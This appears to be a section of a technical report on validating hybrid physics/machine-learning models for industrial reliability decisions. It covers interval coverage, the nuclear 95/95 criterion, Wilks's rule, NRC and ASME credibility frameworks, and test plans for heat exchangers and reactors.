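The main bearing of a wind turbine carries the rotor, and replacing it is a major repair. Operators can prolong its life by renewing the grease in time. Engineers have established formulas for metal fatigue but understand much less about how grease deteriorates. The survey *Scientific Machine Learning through Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2022) describes a hybrid model by Yucesan and Viana in which the base model adds up fatigue damage in the bearing and a learned part describes the damage to the grease.

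In models of this kind, each month adds a share of damage:

damage in a month = revolutions in that month / revolutions to failure under that month's conditions

The bearing fails when total damage reaches 1. Poor grease lowers the number of revolutions to failure, so damage builds up faster. The only data for fitting the model were grades that inspectors gave the grease by eye, so the model includes a classifier that converts the computed damage into ordered grades that can be compared with theirs.

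The case study covers 120 turbines, with one inspection a month for six months. According to the survey, the model proved "accurate and error-free". The survey gives no figures to support this claim, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the inspection data as noisy. Agreement with the inspectors' grades would in any case test the grease model, not the forecast of bearing life. Suppose a bearing lasts 20 years with good grease and 10 with poor grease. After six months, the total damage is 0.025 with good grease and 0.05 with poor grease. Both values are far below the failure level of 1, so six months of data can't show which forecast of bearing life is right.

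*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* reviews 212 studies of models that combine physics with machine learning, most often applied to lithium-ion batteries and bearings. These models consistently predicted better than conventional ones. Developers also claim other advantages over purely learned models, such as working under new conditions and being easier to interpret, but the review finds too little evidence for some of these claims.

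### Coverage on later plant data

An uncertainty interval used for a plant decision has to hold for future measurements. Only the network trained on 60 oil wells has a figure for how often its intervals contained the measurements in such a test, and it contains no simulator. Three of the hybrids had no plant data, and the two with real data, from an oil platform and a power plant, had no intervals.

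| Case | Data | Error | Interval | Coverage on later plant data | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow meter, Edvard Grieg | real, 10 wells | about 70% of predictions within 20% | none | not tested | retrospective test |
| Flow meter, artificial well | simulated | better or worse than the base model, depending on the test | none | no plant data | simulated test |
| Flow meter, network without simulator | real, 60 wells | median 8 to 13% on future data | 95% | 37.5 to 99.5% | retrospective test |
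| Polymer batch | simulated | 0.013 in conversion | none | no plant data | simulated test |
| Carbon capture on a ship | simulated | almost seven times larger at low engine load | none | no plant data | simulated test |
| Superheater | real, one plant | about 2 °C at the corrected sensors | none | not tested | retrospective test |
| Wind-turbine bearing | inspections of 120 turbines | no figure in the survey | no figure in the survey | no figure in the survey | case study |

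## What must be shown before a reliability decision rests on a hybrid model's interval?

Suppose the refinery's oil must leave the heat exchanger below 80 °C. At the planned water flow, the hybrid model predicts 77 °C and reports a standard deviation of 1 °C, so the limit is three standard deviations above the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation, the chance of exceeding the limit is 0.135%, or about 1 in 740.

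### How a slightly wrong interval changes the risk

If the true standard deviation is 1.5 °C, the limit is only two standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it is 2.3%, about 17 times as high. The table also includes a small remaining bias, with the oil on average 0.5 °C hotter than predicted.

| True errors | Chance of exceeding 80 °C | Compared with the reported risk | Coverage of the 95% interval |
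|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.135% | 1 | 95% |
| Bias of 0.5 °C | 0.62% | 4.6 times | 92% |
| Standard deviation of 1.5 °C | 2.3% | 17 times | 81% |
| Both | 4.8% | 35 times | 78% |

The bias alone makes the risk almost five times as high but lowers coverage by only 3 percentage points. In a test with 100 independent cases, coverage varies by about 2 points by chance, so the engineer could easily overlook the bias.

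Good 95% coverage is also weak evidence against rare, large errors, because a miss of 0.1 °C and a miss of 5 °C count the same. Suppose the model's reported uncertainty is correct in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% the oil is about 5 °C hotter than predicted. Coverage is still 94%, but the chance of exceeding the limit is 1.1%, eight times the reported risk. A test with 200 cases has a 13% chance of including none of these large errors.

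Measuring such a tail directly takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the oil is more than 3 °C hotter than predicted in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, the engineer would need 2,995 independent test cases with no error that large, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just below 0.05. Even the 2,458 measurements in the final test of the CTF heat flux models would be too few, and they came from a random split. With less data, she has to assume a shape for the tail, and the calculated risk then depends mostly on that assumption.

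### The 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers usually make a more modest claim, which a realistic number of tests can support. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) describes how US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff have judged critical heat flux models over 40 years. For pressurized water reactors, there must be at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod keeps its cooling during normal operation and expected disturbances.

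The first 95% is a share of cases. The second allows for estimating that share from a limited number of tests. It requires the method to err on the safe side in 95% of the data sets the engineers might have collected.

In practice, the engineers divide each measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. If these ratios are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the 95/95 value is

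l = m − k·s

where k comes from published tables and is larger when there are fewer tests. The lowest permitted ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux is then 1/l, usually rounded up. With m = 1.00 and s = 0.05, 100 tests give k = 1.927 and a limit of 1.11. Ten tests with the same scatter give k = 2.911 and a limit of 1.17. The reactor has to run with more margin because its engineers know less about the model.

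Boiling water reactors have a different target: at least 99.9% of the rods in the core must keep their cooling. For these reactors, engineers use the standard deviation of the measured errors in a separate calculation for the whole core.

For both reactor types, the model's uncertainty comes from comparing predictions with measurements. A standard deviation that a network computes for its own prediction could not replace that comparison.

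### Wilks's rule, and what 59 runs of a hybrid bound

Wilks's method gives a 95/95 value without assuming a normal distribution. Let T be the unknown value that 95% of outputs fall below. One random run has a 95% chance of falling below T, so the chance that 59 independent runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The largest of the 59 outputs is therefore at or above T with at least 95% confidence. With 58 runs the chance is 5.1%, which exceeds the 5% limit, so 59 is the minimum.

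The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which makes the rule attractive for slow simulators. In *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) studied a pipe break in a pressurized water reactor with 46 uncertain parameters and needed only 59 runs for each of three states of the emergency cooling system. They chose the inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads values evenly over their ranges. The rule's proof assumes independent draws, so the 95% confidence holds only approximately.

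The rule bounds only the outputs of the program the engineer runs. Suppose the refinery's real oil temperature varies around 77 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C as flows and inlet temperatures change. Its 95th percentile is 78.6 °C. If the hybrid model reproduces this variation but is always 2 °C too low, its outputs vary around 75 °C. The chance that the largest of 59 runs reaches 78.6 °C is then less than 1%, although the engineer would report 95% confidence. More runs would describe the model's distribution more precisely but would not correct the 2 °C error.

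For the results to apply to the real oil, she has to add a random value for the remaining discrepancy to each run. If she draws it from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the largest of 59 results reaches 78.6 °C with a probability of about 96%. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the probability is only 25%. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as her estimate of the discrepancy, which has to come from measurements.

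She can apply the rule more directly, to the measured errors. If she has 59 independent held-out cases that represent future operation, the largest amount by which a measurement exceeded its prediction is a 95/95 bound on the next such error. The bound includes the bias, however the hybrid was built. But 59 readings from the same week are not independent, because they share the fouling, the thermometer and probably much of the model's error.

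### What regulators and standards bodies have written

The NRC published its framework as a draft for comment in March 2019 and still listed it as a draft in March 2021. The framework records past practice and is not a regulation. Kaizer and colleagues start with the claim that a model can be trusted and break it into smaller goals about the model's data, construction and validation. For each goal, they list several levels of evidence and say which level NRC staff have usually accepted.

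| Goal | Evidence that NRC staff have usually accepted |
|---|---|
| Test on data not used for training | 20 or 30% of the measurements held out |
| Know where the model will be used | plots of every pair of inputs, showing test data throughout the expected range |
| Find regions where the model is unsafe | plots of the error against each input; in recent reviews, up to three inputs at a time |
| Avoid averaging over unlike data | if groups of data differ, a limit based on the worst group |
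| Keep the model within its permitted range | the computer code reports an error outside it, and may stop |
| Apply the model as tested | for pressurized water reactors, the same code with the same options |

Under this approach, a hybrid model would get no credit for its equations. Kaizer and colleagues treat even physics-based models as data-driven and assume no ability to predict beyond what validation has demonstrated. They add that, in the extreme case, engineers could guess the coefficients and still have an acceptable model, as long as they quantified its uncertainty. This seems a sound starting point for hybrids because their physical part may be accurate only when combined with a correction that is not valid under other conditions.

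Accepted practice, however, allows a random split to satisfy the requirement for held-out data. This is too lenient for a neural network, which can learn the biases of individual experiments far more easily than a formula with a few coefficients can.

Kaizer and colleagues also insist on measuring the model's error as engineers will use it. In one of their examples, a test bundle of 25 rods has 36 flow channels, and the code divides each channel into 48 heights, giving 1,728 predictions for one measured critical heat flux. Engineers choose the location with the smallest calculated margin, even if the thermocouples detected overheating elsewhere, because in a reactor they would not know the true location. For a hybrid, this means testing the code's final safety margin as well as the network's correction.

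Work on learned models is less advanced. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a framework for models that predict physical quantities. It sets out axioms about what makes such a model credible, and an assessor checks whether each one can reasonably be shown to hold. Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which people have knowledge beyond the current data. That definition would cover hybrids, but the proposal is a conference presentation, apparently from 2025, and not an NRC requirement.

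NRC staff have started work on machine-learning models before a framework is finished. In *Perspective Change*, Kaizer (2024) listed the credibility of a machine-learning model for one specific phenomenon among his current work. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page lists a March 2026 session on the draft report of the agency's AI tabletop project, which deals with machine-learning-based condition monitoring, and an update on regulatory considerations planned for a September 2026 workshop.

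An older standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) fits the physical part of a heat exchanger model well. The *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009; the 2021 reaffirmation is listed as current) sets out how to quantify a simulation's accuracy for a given variable at a given validation point, allowing for errors in both the simulation and the data. It does not establish accuracy between the tested points, where a flexible correction may behave differently. It also leaves open whether the error is acceptable for a reliability decision, because validation in this sense only measures the model's error, as *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) explains.

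ASME's committee on machine-learning models, VVUQ 70, has been working on a credibility framework and met again in May 2026, according to the symposium programme (ASME, 2026), but it does not appear to have published a standard yet. The same programme includes a presentation on the release of VVUQ 50.1, a guide to the life cycle of computational models in advanced manufacturing. The guide covers requirements, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. This is useful for hybrids because their accuracy can change after deployment, but the guide is about computational models in general.

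Some research on credibility covers hybrid models. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning in a Manufacturing Process Application* (2021) presents a framework for a learned model that predicts a setting for a manufacturing process and includes a physics-based adjustment. But general advice is scarce. Håkansson and Blackett (2025) reviewed the field for the Swedish nuclear regulator in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*. The regulator concluded from their work that guidance on which method to use for which application is evidently lacking.

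### A sequence of tests

An engineer who wants to rely on a hybrid's interval can still build a test plan from these documents and the failures of earlier models. She should first write down the limit, the direction in which an error is unsafe, and the risk the plant can accept. If she chooses the criterion after seeing the results, she may choose one the model happens to meet.

Next, she holds out whole experiments, machines or plants. Lawal and colleagues recommend that the data used to set the interval's width also be split by deployment unit. If the equipment changes over time, the test period must also come after the training period.

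The number of independent units limits how strong a reliability claim can be. Applying Wilks's rule to a new experiment, rather than a new reading, requires an error from each of 59 independent experiments. The public critical heat flux database pools 59 sources, so it would barely be large enough even if those sources were a random sample of all experiments. Data from five similar heat exchangers support a much weaker claim about a sixth.

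Coverage then has to be measured separately for each operating region, with unsafe misses counted on their own. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the worst group's coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average even when conditions had shifted only slightly. Small regions make this difficult. If a region has only 20 test cases and the true coverage there is 80%, there is a one-in-five chance that at least 18 of the measurements fall inside their intervals. Testing many regions also raises the risk of false alarms. Kaizer and colleagues warn that 14 separate tests at the usual 5% significance level have a more than 50% chance of producing at least one. For a safety limit, taking more measurements after an alarm is usually better than dismissing it as chance.

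The hybrid should also be compared with its base model, and the comparison should account for the measurements used in training. Suppose the engineer has 30 critical heat flux measurements. If she leaves an established correlation as it is, she can use all 30 to set its 95/95 limit. If the measured-to-predicted ratios average 1 and have a standard deviation of 7%, k is 2.220 and the limit is 1.18. If she trains a correction on 20 of the measurements, only ten remain to set the limit, and k rises to 2.911. Even if the correction lowers the standard deviation to 5%, the limit only falls to 1.17, so the much more accurate model gives the reactor almost no extra margin.

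With thousands of measurements, this disadvantage disappears and the better accuracy provides usable margin. The engineer should still compare the largest unsafe errors as well as the average errors, because a hybrid can improve the average and still make enormous overpredictions, as the Biasi hybrid did in CTF.

After these tests she can define where the model may be used. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) recommends specifying the domains of calibration, validation and application. Setting separate bounds on each input also allows combinations that were not tested. Kaizer and colleagues quote an engineer who called the region of actual use a "hyper-jelly bean" inside a many-dimensional box. Plotting the inputs in pairs reveals some of the box's empty corners, and the five inputs of the heat flux hybrids would need ten plots. The permitted region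 must also lie within the valid range of the base model, unless tests of the complete hybrid cover the part outside it.

Every condition outside that region needs a fallback that has been tested there. Reducing the correction to zero is not enough if the base model is also untested. The program could stop, use a validated conservative formula or request a measurement. Sometimes physics provides a bound without any data. Oil cooled by water can't leave the exchanger hotter than it entered, so oil that enters below 80 °C will also leave below 80 °C, whatever the simulator and the network predict. The engineer should also estimate how often the fallback will be needed. In the power plant data, weighted conformal prediction gave no usable interval in 95% of the hot hours, so the fallback would have replaced the model in nearly all of them.

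Finally, she freezes the approved version and monitors it. Kaizer and colleagues call for validating a model again when a change of code or options could affect its inputs. By the same reasoning, retraining the network or retuning θ creates a new model that needs new tests.

Counting misses can reveal a large loss of coverage. A correct 95% interval should miss two or three of 50 independent readings. An alarm set to sound at seven misses has a 1.2% chance of sounding if the interval is correct, and a 90% chance if coverage has fallen to 80%. But a well that gets one or two tests a month would take two to four years to supply 50 readings, so individual large errors need investigation as soon as they occur. Fifty readings also cannot confirm a risk of 1 in 1,000, so protection against rare errors has to come from extra margin or an independent safety system.

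### A fixed margin or a learned interval?

A plant could avoid many of these problems by adding a fixed safety margin to the hybrid's prediction. Nuclear safety analysis traditionally took a similar approach, combining pessimistic simulators with pessimistic assumptions. According to Yu and colleagues, the NRC changed its licensing framework in 1989 to also permit realistic calculations with an explicit uncertainty analysis.

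The main argument for a fixed margin is that it doesn't shrink when the members of an ensemble happen to agree. It is also easy to inspect, and it can cover a weakness that engineers know about but can't model. For example, the usual temperature limit for the fuel's metal cladding is 1,200 °C, but Yu and colleagues used a limit of 600 °C for their simulator's output because the simulator divides the core too coarsely to calculate local peaks.

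However, such a margin makes the result hard to interpret. In the least favourable of their three cooling states, the calculated probability of staying below 600 °C was 83%, which does not show how likely the real cladding is to exceed 1,200 °C. Kaizer and colleagues object to corrections based on judgement for a related reason. NRC staff generally avoid adding more than 1% to a model's uncertainty in this way, because there is often little reason to choose one value over another.

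A fixed margin can be calculated from measured errors rather than set by judgement, as the 95/95 limit for critical heat flux is. In practice, the choice is often between one width for all conditions and a width that a learned model adjusts.

Suppose a hybrid model's errors have a standard deviation of 2% at normal load, where the plant spends 90% of its time, and 6% at low load. The table compares four intervals.

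| Interval | Coverage at normal load | Coverage at low load |
|---|---|---|
| ±5.1% everywhere, set from all errors together | 99% | 60% |
| Learned and correct: ±3.9% at normal load, ±11.8% at low load | 95% | 95% |
| Learned but wrong at low load: ±3.9% everywhere | 95% | 49% |
| ±11.8% everywhere, set from the low-load errors | over 99.9% | 95% |

The first interval has 95% coverage overall but falls short of that at low load, so a fixed width is not automatically conservative. A correct learned interval is clearly better. But if the learned width is wrong, coverage at low load is even worse than with the fixed width. The last row corresponds to the NRC practice of using the worst group of data. It is the safest choice here, but its interval at normal load is three times as wide as necessary, so a power plant would lose output.

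If the plant can accept that drawback, the fixed width from the worst region is preferable because it doesn't depend on the learned width being right. Otherwise, the engineer could let the learned interval widen the ±5.1% margin but never narrow it. Coverage at low load would then be 95% if the learned width is correct and 60% if it is wrong in the way shown. Because 60% is still far too low for a safety limit, she would need enough held-out cases at low load to show that the widening works before relying on it.
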